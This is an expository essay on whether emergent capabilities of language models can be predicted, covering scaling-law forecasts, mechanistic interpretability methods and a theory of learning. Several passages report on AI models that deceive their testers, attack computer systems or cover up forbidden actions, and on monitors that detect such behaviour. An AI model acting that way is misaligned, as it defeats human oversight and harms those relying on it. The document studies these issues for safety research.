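If a strict score hides steady progress, a forecaster can predict a smoother measure and convert the result into the strict score. In 2023, Wei called it an open question whether anyone could use the losses and accuracies of several small models to predict a large model's loss and, from that, its score on a strict test. He had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could.

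Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tried it on multiple-choice tests. They trained 16 small models, which they called a ladder, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The forecast had two steps:

1. Predict the task loss, which measures how improbable the model finds the correct answers, from the number of parameters N and training tokens D: L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.
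2. Predict accuracy from the task loss with an S-shaped curve: accuracy = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b.

The researchers fitted all the constants to the small models. The curve in the second step is flat when the loss is high, steep in the middle and flat again near the maximum score, so it can represent a rapid rise in scores.

They then forecast the scores of two models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. All the small models together took less than 1% of the computing power used for these two. On four of the eight tests, both forecasts were within 2 percentage points of the actual score, and the average error over all eight was about 4 points. When Bhagia and colleagues tried to forecast accuracy directly from size and data, the average error was over 30 points.

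Bhagia and colleagues chose a test format that suits forecasting. Their models were shown the possible answers one at a time, and the answer to which a model gave the highest probability counted as its choice. They avoided the more familiar format, in which the model sees all the options and replies with a letter, because models show no ability at it until they have several billion parameters. Their success is therefore weak evidence that forecasts would work for abilities the small models lack. They also left out two tests on which the small models' results were too noisy.

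### The forecasts of GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two earlier forecasts that extrapolated much further. In one, made shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on the company's internal code, using models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. It fitted the smaller models' losses to L(C) = aCᵇ + c, where C is computing power and c is the loss that no amount of scaling would remove. The prediction was very accurate.

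The other forecast concerned HumanEval, a set of programming problems on which a program passes or fails. Here OpenAI used models with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's computing power and fitted

−average of log(pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

where α and k are positive constants, and this k has nothing to do with the length of an answer.

The formula fits the pᵏ argument well, because if −log p follows a power law, so does −log(pᵏ), which is k times as large. A strict score can therefore be smooth when plotted as a logarithm, provided researchers can measure it while it is still tiny.

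OpenAI registered its HumanEval predictions before GPT-4's training ended. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. The formula covers only problems that every small model solved at least once in many attempts, so OpenAI was forecasting how an existing ability would improve.

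The report gives Hindsight Neglect as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict. In this test, a model must judge whether somebody was right to take a bet, given the odds, when the outcome suggests the opposite answer. Larger models had been doing worse on it, so anyone extrapolating would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Wei calls this kind of reversal "a great example of emergence" and doubts that another metric would have made it look predictable.

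These results are old, and the tests are now largely too easy for leading models, but the approach has held up reasonably well. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, used 130 training runs at Apple to apply nearly the same formula to twelve benchmarks, including HumanEval and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with exact answers. For models with up to 6.7 times the computing power of those used to fit the formula, the predictions were off by about 2 points on average, and by 5.6 points on GSM8K.

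Krajewski and colleagues also found that the direct forecast beat the two-step one, because errors in the first step carry over into the second. Bhagia and colleagues found the reverse. It's hard to say which method is better in general, because the two groups used different formulas and forecast different distances ahead. Bhagia and colleagues' 7- and 13-billion-parameter models were trained with roughly 80 and 200 times as much computing power as the largest model on their ladder. Krajewski and colleagues, too, fitted their curves only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance.

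### Forecasting an ability that small models don't have yet

Forecasting an emergent ability in the sense of Wei and colleagues is harder, because every available model may still be guessing.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to get some information out of such models. Fine-tuning a model on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and more fine-tuning examples bring it forward further. Their method works like this:

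1. Take copies of a small model saved at different points in pretraining. With only a few worked examples in the prompt, they all perform at about chance.
2. Fine-tune each copy on different amounts of data for the task.
3. Fit score = A·max(E − L, 0) + B. The score stays at B until the pretraining loss L falls below a threshold E, and then rises with slope A.
4. Model how the threshold moves with the number of fine-tuning examples D: E = k·(log D)^α + C.
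5. Reduce D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The resulting E is the loss at which the ability should appear without fine-tuning.

The team fitted this to a 3-billion-parameter model and checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion. The predicted threshold was within 0.1 units of loss of the actual one on all four benchmarks. They then held back the later copies of the small model to see how early they could have made the forecast. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the ability appeared at 4.3 times the computing power of the best model they needed for the forecast. The figure was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for a grammar test and 1.9 for a test of common sense.

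That is useful warning, but Snell and colleagues compare it unfavourably with the factor of 1,000 in OpenAI's forecast. They also don't know why the method works. Fine-tuning might speed up a change inside the network or bring out an ability the network already has. In another trial, they predicted that Meta's LLaMA 2 models would begin to solve problems from APPS, a hard programming benchmark, at about 325 billion parameters. Nobody can check this, since the largest LLaMA 2 model released had 70 billion.

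Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, trained no models at all. They collected the scores of 77 public base models from 21 families on standard benchmarks. Three weighted combinations of the scores, roughly corresponding to general ability, reasoning and programming, accounted for about 97% of the variation. Within a family, these capabilities rose in proportion to the logarithm of computing power, though some families got more from the same computing power than others. In symbols,

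S ≈ θ·log C + ν

score on a harder task ≈ σ(β·S + α)

where S is the set of capabilities, θ and ν belong to the family, β and α belong to the harder task, and σ is an S-shaped curve.

With so many models, the gaps between neighbouring points shrink. Ruan and his co-authors tested four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, two of them in arithmetic. The apparent jumps turned out to be steep but smooth curves. They could often predict where stronger models would start to succeed by fitting curves to the results of weaker ones, some barely above chance. They also used models that did much worse than GPT-4 to predict its results on tests of agents, which take a series of actions to complete a task.

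The main weakness of this method is that it predicts some scores from others. The forecast of GPT-4's results as an agent used its existing results on ordinary benchmarks. A model that is only planned has no benchmark results, so the forecaster has to estimate them from its computing power. That requires knowing how efficiently its model family will use that power, which nobody knows in advance for a new family.

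### If only the whole answer counts

Wei objects that the strict metric is often the one people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and how much credit 37 deserves is unclear. Partial credit can also reward answers that are far off. In an example from Berti and colleagues, a model that gives 2724 as the sum of 4237 and 5487 has only one wrong token, but its answer is 7,000 too low.

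In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares the problem to hurdling. As an athlete trains, the height they can jump rises steadily, but their chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. The steady measurement of height is correct, but the athlete still went from hitting the hurdle to clearing it.

Proponents can accept all this, because they want smooth metrics for forecasting and can still judge the finished model by a strict one. The forecasts of GPT-4's pass rates and of GSM8K accuracy were for strict scores. Schaeffer and his co-authors say that anyone who prefers a strict metric may need far more test data. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) proposes getting it by sampling answers until one passes and counting the attempts. If a model typically needs 5,000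 attempts, its success rate is about 1 in 5,000, which an ordinary test would record as zero. The method does not suit multiple-choice questions, where guessing alone often succeeds.

Multiple-choice scores are also hard to forecast because they depend on how the model spreads probability over the wrong options, as *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) points out. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 is scored correct if the three wrong answers have 0.2 each, but incorrect if one of them has 0.5.

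The reply is weaker for long tasks. Suppose a task needs 500 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right with probability 0.99 completes the task less than 1% of the time, while one with probability 0.999 completes it 61% of the time. An error of less than one percentage point in forecasting per-step accuracy can therefore become an error of about 60 points in forecasting task completion. Real systems can sometimes notice and repair their mistakes, which makes the calculation even less reliable. So per-step accuracy may improve smoothly and predictably while task completion, the result people care about, remains hard to forecast.

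### Did the smooth metrics come too late?

Another objection is that researchers found the smooth metrics only after they had seen the jumps. When the Stanford group rescored GPT-3's answers, it already knew where the model's accuracy rose. Barak argues more generally that we may not know how to divide a complex task into simpler, predictable parts until something has solved it. So a forecaster could predict a model's loss exactly and still not know which new tasks the model will be able to do.

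Schaeffer and his co-authors warn that BIG-Bench offers so many combinations of task, metric and model family that some would show jumps by chance. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 families, there are about 88,000 combinations. But having so many also makes it easier to find a metric without a jump.

In their defence, the Brier score dates from 1950 and edit distance is also a standard measure, so nobody invented either one to make the jumps disappear. A better answer is to make forecasts in advance, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. Ruan and colleagues also did this, publishing their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checking them that September against 20 newer models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The predictions held up on the four supposedly emergent tasks. Snell and colleagues avoid the objection with a method that needs no smooth metric for the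 task, which matters because they still saw jumps on two benchmarks when they scored by probability.

This view leads to a research programme that is fairly cheap compared with explaining a network's internals. Developers would train a series of small models, test them with enough questions to measure very low success rates, and publish their forecasts before each large training run. OpenAI said in 2023 that it hoped registering predictions in this way would become a common goal in the field. These methods would not help predict behaviour that nobody has thought to test for.

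## The view that trained models can be reverse-engineered

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a trained network computes, and hope to find behaviour that external tests would miss. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that many of the dangers of AI come from not knowing how it works. Developers can't see the mechanisms behind a model's behaviour, he writes, so they can't "meaningfully predict" harmful behaviour or rule it out.

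Amodei doesn't think testing solves this problem, because a model that deceives people could also deceive its testers. He compares such tests to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. He wants an "MRI for AI" that would show a tendency to lie or seek power, as well as the weaknesses that let users trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. In 2025 he said he would bet strongly on having this within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

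In 2021, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic compared reverse-engineering a trained model to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They hoped the work would explain known safety problems, identify new ones and perhaps anticipate those of models that nobody had yet built (quoted in testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*). Anticipating the problems of future models is the hardest of these aims, since a model can't be inspected until it exists. Most of the evidence so far comes from finished models and concerns what they do with particular inputs.

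### Why a single neuron is hard to read

Besides attention heads, a transformer contains layers of neurons, which process the information at each token. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a parameter, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. The resulting number is the neuron's activation.

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, was among the first to study individual neurons systematically. Between 2014 and 2020, researchers found neurons in image-recognition networks that responded to recognisable things. One detected cars, partly by responding to other neurons that detected wheels below the car. In language models, however, Olah and Amodei's team found that most neurons responded to a mix of unrelated words and concepts.

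The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts. The network can give each concept a combination of activations, like three arrows at 120 degrees to each other:

cat = (1, 0)  car = (−0.5, 0.87)  bridge = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer can check for a concept by multiplying the two activations by that concept's two numbers and adding the results. If only "cat" is present, the check gives 1 for "cat" and −0.5 for each of the other two concepts, and a threshold at zero removes the negative values. If two concepts are present, the check gives about 0.5 for each of them. If all three are present, the activations cancel out and the information is lost.

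This arrangement works well as long as few concepts occur together, and any one passage of text involves only a tiny share of the concepts a model represents. But anyone who watched only the first neuron would see its activation change for cats, cars and bridges, and would struggle to say what it was for.

### How a sparse dictionary extracts features

If networks store concepts this way, researchers have to recover the combinations. The standard tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network that they train on the activity of the original one:

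1. Record the activity x of a layer while the model reads a large amount of text.
2. Turn x into a much longer list of numbers, a = f(W₁x), where f sets everything below a threshold to zero.
3. Try to rebuild the original activity from that list: x̂ = W₂a.
4. Adjust W₁ and W₂ to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(penalty for active entries).

Each entry in the long list is a feature, and W₂ is the dictionary, which gives the pattern of activity for each feature. The penalty makes the dictionary sparse, meaning that only a few features are active at a time. A larger λ gives fewer active features but a less accurate reconstruction.

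Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it, or have an AI model do so. According to Amodei, Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, including one for "genres of music that express discontent". He thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. Features can also affect behaviour. When Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

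Training a dictionary does not guarantee that its features are the units the model uses. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". A general feature for saying "during" should have been active on all twelve, but no feature was. Larger dictionaries also tended to have narrower features. The number of features therefore depends as much on the dictionary as on the model.

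### Tracing one answer

Ameisen and colleagues built a replacement model, which uses features in place of neurons, to show how a model gets from a question to an answer, since a list of features does not show this. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict the output of a layer of neurons from its input. In their version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of every later one.

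They first tried this on an 18-layer research model, using up to 10 million features. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. They had left out prompts that the original got wrong and easy prompts, on which it was more than 80% confident.

A replacement model that differs from the original half the time is a poor guide to any particular answer, so the researchers adjust it for each prompt. They copy the original's attention patterns and add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce its activity. These adjustments guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original, so the matching output does not show that the two work in the same way.

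From this they draw an attribution graph, a diagram of the influences that led to one output token. Its nodes are the active features, the words of the prompt, the error terms and the possible outputs. The influence of a source s on a target t is

influence of s on t = aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ is the strength of the connection. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a strength of 0.5, it contributes 1.5. The contributions to a feature add up to its total input.

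Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections. An algorithm removes those with little effect on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explanation. Hundreds of nodes often remain, and the researchers group related ones by hand.

The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model, which researchers test by changing features in that model. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between a graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another and the effect of switching the first feature off, which is good evidence that the graphs reflect something real. But when they compared whole patterns of activity after a change, the replacement model diverged further from the original with each layer.

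### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small commercial model at the time, using a dictionary of 30 million features. They gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it completed the sentence with "Austin". The model might have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

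The graph contained both steps. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated a group the researchers called "say a capital", and this group combined with the Texas features to activate "say Austin". The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

To test the graph, the researchers suppressed groups of features in the original model by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual value. They also gave the model the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, found the features that stood for California, and used them to replace the Texas features.

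| Change to the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" weaken, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken, while "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model gives answers that are not capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

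The last result is the most convincing. Replacing a model's representation of Texas should not make it answer "Sacramento" if it had only memorised a sentence about Dallas and Austin. The researchers labelled and grouped the features before measuring any effects, so they could not adjust the groups to suit the results. Some of the changes inside the model follow automatically from the way they intervene, so they regard the changes in its answers as better evidence.

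The direct connection also matters because it shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku partly recalled a memorised answer to this prompt and partly worked it out, which its answer alone could not have shown. Earlier in the debate about emergence, it seemed that a network must do one or the other.

The method also showed that the model sometimes plans its rhymes in advance, which the researchers had not expected. They thought it would choose a rhyming word only when it reached the end of a line. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found such plans in about half the poems they examined. Nobody had designed the model to plan, so this is a clear case of emergent behaviour that researchers identified by examining a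 model's internals.

When the model added two numbers, separate circuits computed the last digit of the sum and its approximate size. The model also used some of the same features in other contexts that required addition. Krakauer and colleagues want to see this kind of reuse before they call an ability emergent.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are selected successes, and even these cover only a small fraction of what the model was doing. A trained researcher could often spot the main mechanism in ten minutes and understand the overall picture in an hour or two, though testing that understanding could take longer.

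Attention causes many of the failures. The graphs take the attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved between words but not why. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain how the model located it. Likewise, when the model picked 1945 from a list of dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that it chose option B because B was marked as correct, but not how it had identified the right date.

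Error terms sometimes prevent researchers from tracing a behaviour to its source. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a request for malware with oddly spelled and capitalised words, which it refused. They could not trace the refusal back to its source because almost every node for the garbled words was an error term. This is a serious gap in a method meant to help with unexpected inputs, because a dictionary trained on ordinary text is likely to be least accurate on strange ones.

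Graphs also omit inactive features, which can matter as much as active ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default and turn off when the prompt contains a familiar name. To explain why the model invented an answer, a researcher has to find out why those features were inactive, and tens of millions of features are inactive on any prompt.

For these reasons, Lindsey and colleagues warn that if they searched a model with their tools and found nothing wrong, that would be only very modest evidence that the model is safe.

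### Repairs and successors

Researchers have since tackled several of these gaps. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, traced a behaviour that depended mainly on attention. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-choice questions, but when they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to use the answer to do harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1%. Features that detect harm and a feature linked to refusal were together reducing certain heads' attention to the correct option. Suppressing the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93%.

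A more complete solution is to replace the attention layers with readable features as well. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) does this throughout GPT-2, using separate dictionaries for the parts of attention that determine which positions information is read from and for the part that carries the information across. GPT-2, released in 2019, is tiny by current standards, so it is unclear how well this would work in a large model.

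Other researchers study the network's parameters instead of its activity. An attribution graph explains one answer to one prompt, but the parameters are the same for every prompt, so a description of them would apply to all prompts. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain that parameters are hard to interpret because, when features share neurons, some connections between them are side effects of the sharing and do nothing useful. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections join features that were never active together in millions of tokens of text, and nothing in the parameters distinguishes these connections from the ones the model uses. Turner and colleagues studied the problem in a single-layer transformer, so reading a whole model from its parameters is still a long way off.

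Other tools are faster but less detailed. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, translates the activity of an intermediate layer into words. A Jacobian records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, and the lens averages Jacobians over many positions in a text. Some positions add mostly noise, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sorted the activity into clusters and largely discarded the clusters that gave poor translations. Their version was better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. The lens can show that a model is representing Texas, but it doesn't by itself show how that representation will affect the model's output.

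Developers could also build models that are easier to interpret. One example is *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, an OpenAI project included on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools. In a weight-sparse network, most of the parameters are zero, so each neuron has few connections to trace. This could help with future models but not with those already in use.

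### Are the neurons legible after all?

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability start-up Goodfire, questioned the reason for using dictionaries at all. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers have misread the evidence for superposition and can study most neurons directly.

Cammarata begins with InceptionV1, the image-recognition network in which he and Olah had found some of the original examples. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had made sense. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with changes to its architecture that help deep layers learn, and reports that 99–100% of those neurons became easy to interpret. He got broadly legible networks across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller networks used coarser categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, whereas superposition would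 suggest that they combine unrelated things in the same neuron.

For language models, he proposes that a neuron starts with one meaning and develops others from it. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron had two unrelated jobs.

Cammarata's main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The audit counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. By contrast, in 2023 a project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

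He acknowledges that both numbers depend on what counts as one job. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to steam engines and to stories about other voyages. A researcher could count that as one job or three, depending on how much weight they give to weak activations and how broad a category they accept.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide firmer evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. They had AI agents study neurons and describe them in plain language, then tested the descriptions. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because a random passage is unlikely to mention the subject a neuron responds to,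 such as Colorado.

A harder test was to switch a neuron off and use its description to simulate what it would have done. When the neuron would have been strongly active, the simulation repaired 73% of the damage that any simulation could have repaired. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens, which suggests they understood what the neurons respond to.

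Other researchers reached a similar conclusion by looking at what neurons contribute. In the model Llama-3.1-8B, one neuron is active both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The two are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Most facts were spread across many neurons, but those neurons usually had related meanings.

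Individual neurons are probably much easier to read than most researchers believed a few years ago, but large models still use many of them for each token. Tigges and colleagues found that removing the weakest 92% of activations in the model's experts increased loss by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

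Describing the neurons behind one token would take nearly three million words at ten words per neuron. Many of these neurons probably have routine functions, such as detecting that the text is about numbers, and an explanation could leave them out. But researchers would still have to work out which neurons matter and how they combine. This may be why estimates of progress differ so much. In an article on reactions to Cammarata's essay, Newsroom America (2026) reported that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center puts researchers' understanding of leading models at less than 0.01%. His estimate is compatible with 90% of neurons having one main function, because a model's workings also include everything the neurons do together.

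### The research programme

Each token involves hundreds of thousands of neurons, so people can't do most of the analysis by hand. AI agents already write and test descriptions, as in Tigges and colleagues' work, and they can also choose which neurons to examine. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used either a Claude agent or a simple search to select neurons for safety tasks. The chosen neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

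Automation makes it more urgent to know when an explanation is wrong, and the field is weak at this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses, uncorrected for the number of comparisons, found brain activity that seemed to track the people's emotions. Common interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to state how uncertain an explanation is and test it against specific alternatives. Agents that generate millions of explanations will need these checks built in.

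Amodei wants more scientists to work on interpretability, and he wants governments to require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability. He also supports limits on chip exports to China, partly because a lead for democratic countries could give researchers more time. In 2025 he opposed making model scans compulsory because it was not yet clear what a law should require. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, reported that by September 2026 every leading AI company had a team trying to understand its own models.

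The main aim of Anthropic's team used to be the most ambitious version of the programme, which is to understand networks completely by breaking them into parts. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has turned to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers learn less from reading it. Some models have also attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what those models were "thinking" at the time.

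These tasks require less than full reverse-engineering. A monitor that recognises a few important concepts can detect misbehaviour as it happens, even if most of the network remains unexplained. It gives much less advance warning than Amodei hoped for, because it can't detect the behaviour until it has begun. The team still wants to anticipate how training will shape the behaviour of future models, which would require knowing how the mechanisms form.

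## The view that a mathematical theory of learning is coming

Training produces every mechanism that interpretability researchers find, so a theory of training might explain why those mechanisms form and predict some of them in advance. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a theory is beginning to take shape. The paper calls it learning mechanics because it would describe how training moves a network through its possible parameter settings, much as classical mechanics describes how forces move objects. In this analogy, parameter updates correspond to forces, and a network settles where its loss is low, roughly as a ball settles in a valley.

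Simon and colleagues think the problem with neural networks, which are often called black boxes, is "not opacity, but complexity". The network's design, its data, its objective and the rule for updating its parameters are all explicit. Researchers can also record every parameter at every step and repeat the experiment as often as their budget allows, which no biologist or economist can do in their own field. The difficulty is that billions of parameters interact and nobody has a good mathematical description of the data. This fairly describes the position of someone who trains a network, but outsiders cannot see the data or the parameters of most leading commercial models.

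Learning mechanics would deal with this complexity by coarse-graining the process of training. It would predict overall quantities, such as average loss, without trying to predict most individual parameters.

Simon and colleagues list seven things they want from the theory. It should be:

- fundamental, meaning that it starts from the rule for updating parameters;
- mathematical;
- predictive, with claims that simple experiments can check;
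- comprehensive, covering the training process, the internal representations and the final parameters in one picture;
- intuitive;
- useful to engineers and to people working on safety;
- humble, meaning that it states where it stops applying.

The first and third together distinguish it from the forecasting methods described earlier, because a fundamental theory would derive the constants that forecasters now have to fit to data.

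They also say that learning mechanics would be the physics of deep learning, mechanistic interpretability its biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals its psychology. Most of the emergent behaviour that worries people belongs to the psychology, the level farthest from the physics. Simon and colleagues accept this, and expect interpretability to connect the two. Theorists could test assumptions that interpretability researchers now take for granted, such as that each circuit sits in an identifiable part of the network, and interpretability researchers could give theorists phenomena to explain.

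### Five kinds of evidence

The case for optimism rests on five bodies of work:

1. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly.
2. Networks often become easier to describe when one treats them as infinitely large.
3. Simple laws, such as scaling laws, describe some overall quantities.
4. Theorists can work out what some of the settings chosen by developers do.
5. Different networks often end up alike.

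Networks are easier to analyse in the limit of infinite size because their behaviour depends on the whole population of neurons, not on individual ones. There are two such limits, though, and a small experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce shows how much they differ, even in a network of 200 neurons. The network had to imitate a "teacher" with three neurons. When the experimenters multiplied the network's output by 30, its parameters hardly moved, although the loss still fell. When they multiplied the output by 0.1, the parameters grew and gathered around the teacher's three directions. Theorists call the first kind of training lazy and the second rich. They can calculate the results of lazy training almost completely, but it is a poor model of how abilities arise because the network forms no new internal features, so the relevant case is rich training, which is harder to analyse.

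A law about curvature shows how the third kind of evidence can develop into an explanation. The learning rate, η, sets the size of each training step. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature h, each step multiplies the network's distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh. With η = 0.1 and h = 25, that factor is −1.5, so each step overshoots the bottom, lands farther away on the other side, and makes the network worse. Steps are stable only if h is below 2/η, which is 20 in this example. Researchers found that when a network trains on all its data at every step, the sharpest curvature around it typically climbs to about 2/η and then hovers there. Theorists have since explained that it hovers because the oscillations push the network towards flatter ground. They still cannot explain why the curvature climbs in realistic networks.

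The most practical success has been in choosing hyperparameters, the settings developers use for training. The best learning rate for a narrow network is usually wrong for a wide one. Theorists worked out how to rescale the settings with width so that the best value stays nearly the same, which lets developers tune a small model and reuse the result on a large one. This method predicts how well a large model will train, but not what it will do afterwards.

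As for the fifth, image generators of different designs produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. If networks converge like this, one theory could cover many of them. But Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the apparent convergence of internal representations depends heavily on how one measures similarity. The work on attention patterns also found that networks differing only in their random seed can acquire the same ability at different times. A theory of what networks have in common may therefore not predict when a particular network will learn something.

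### Sudden learning on a timetable

The oldest of the solvable networks is directly relevant to emergence. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) removed the simple function that each neuron normally applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. The resulting network can compute only what a single layer could, yet it still learns in bursts separated by periods of little progress.

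Such a network learns patterns, meaning links between groups of inputs and groups of outputs. In data about living things, one pattern might separate plants from animals and a weaker one might separate robins from canaries. Each pattern has a strength s, which one can calculate from the data. In the simplest case, the network represents a pattern by the product of two weights, a in the first layer and b in the second, and training changes them as follows:

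τ · da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ · db/dt = a(s − ab)

Here τ is a constant that gets larger as the learning rate gets smaller. Each weight grows at a rate proportional to the other, so while both are tiny, neither makes much progress. If they start out equal, their product u = ab follows

τ · du/dt = 2u(s − u)

which is also the equation for a population that grows until it runs short of food. Solving it gives the time at which the pattern reaches half its final strength, starting from a small value u₀:

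t = (τ/2s) · ln(s/u₀ − 1)

With τ = 1 and u₀ = 0.001, the formula gives 1.9 for a pattern of strength 2 and 3.5 for a pattern of strength 1. The full solution shows how far each has got at other times:

| Time | Pattern of strength 2 | Pattern of strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | under 1% |
| 2 | 60% | 5% |
| 3 | 99% | 29% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% |
| 5 | 100% | 96% |

Someone watching this network would see little change at first, then two separate jumps. No new process begins at either jump. While u is small, it grows by a constant factor in each unit of time, so a chart with a logarithmic axis would show steady progress from the start, as one did for the pass rates in OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4. A smaller starting value makes the jump look more dramatic. If u₀ is a thousand times smaller, the weaker pattern takes 6.9 units of time to get halfway, but its climb from 10% to 90% still takes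 2.2 units.

The result is attractive because every quantity in the formula is available before training begins. The strengths come from the data, and the experimenter chooses the learning rate and the starting size. In this case, researchers can therefore predict both the order and the timing of sudden learning by calculation, without training a series of smaller models.

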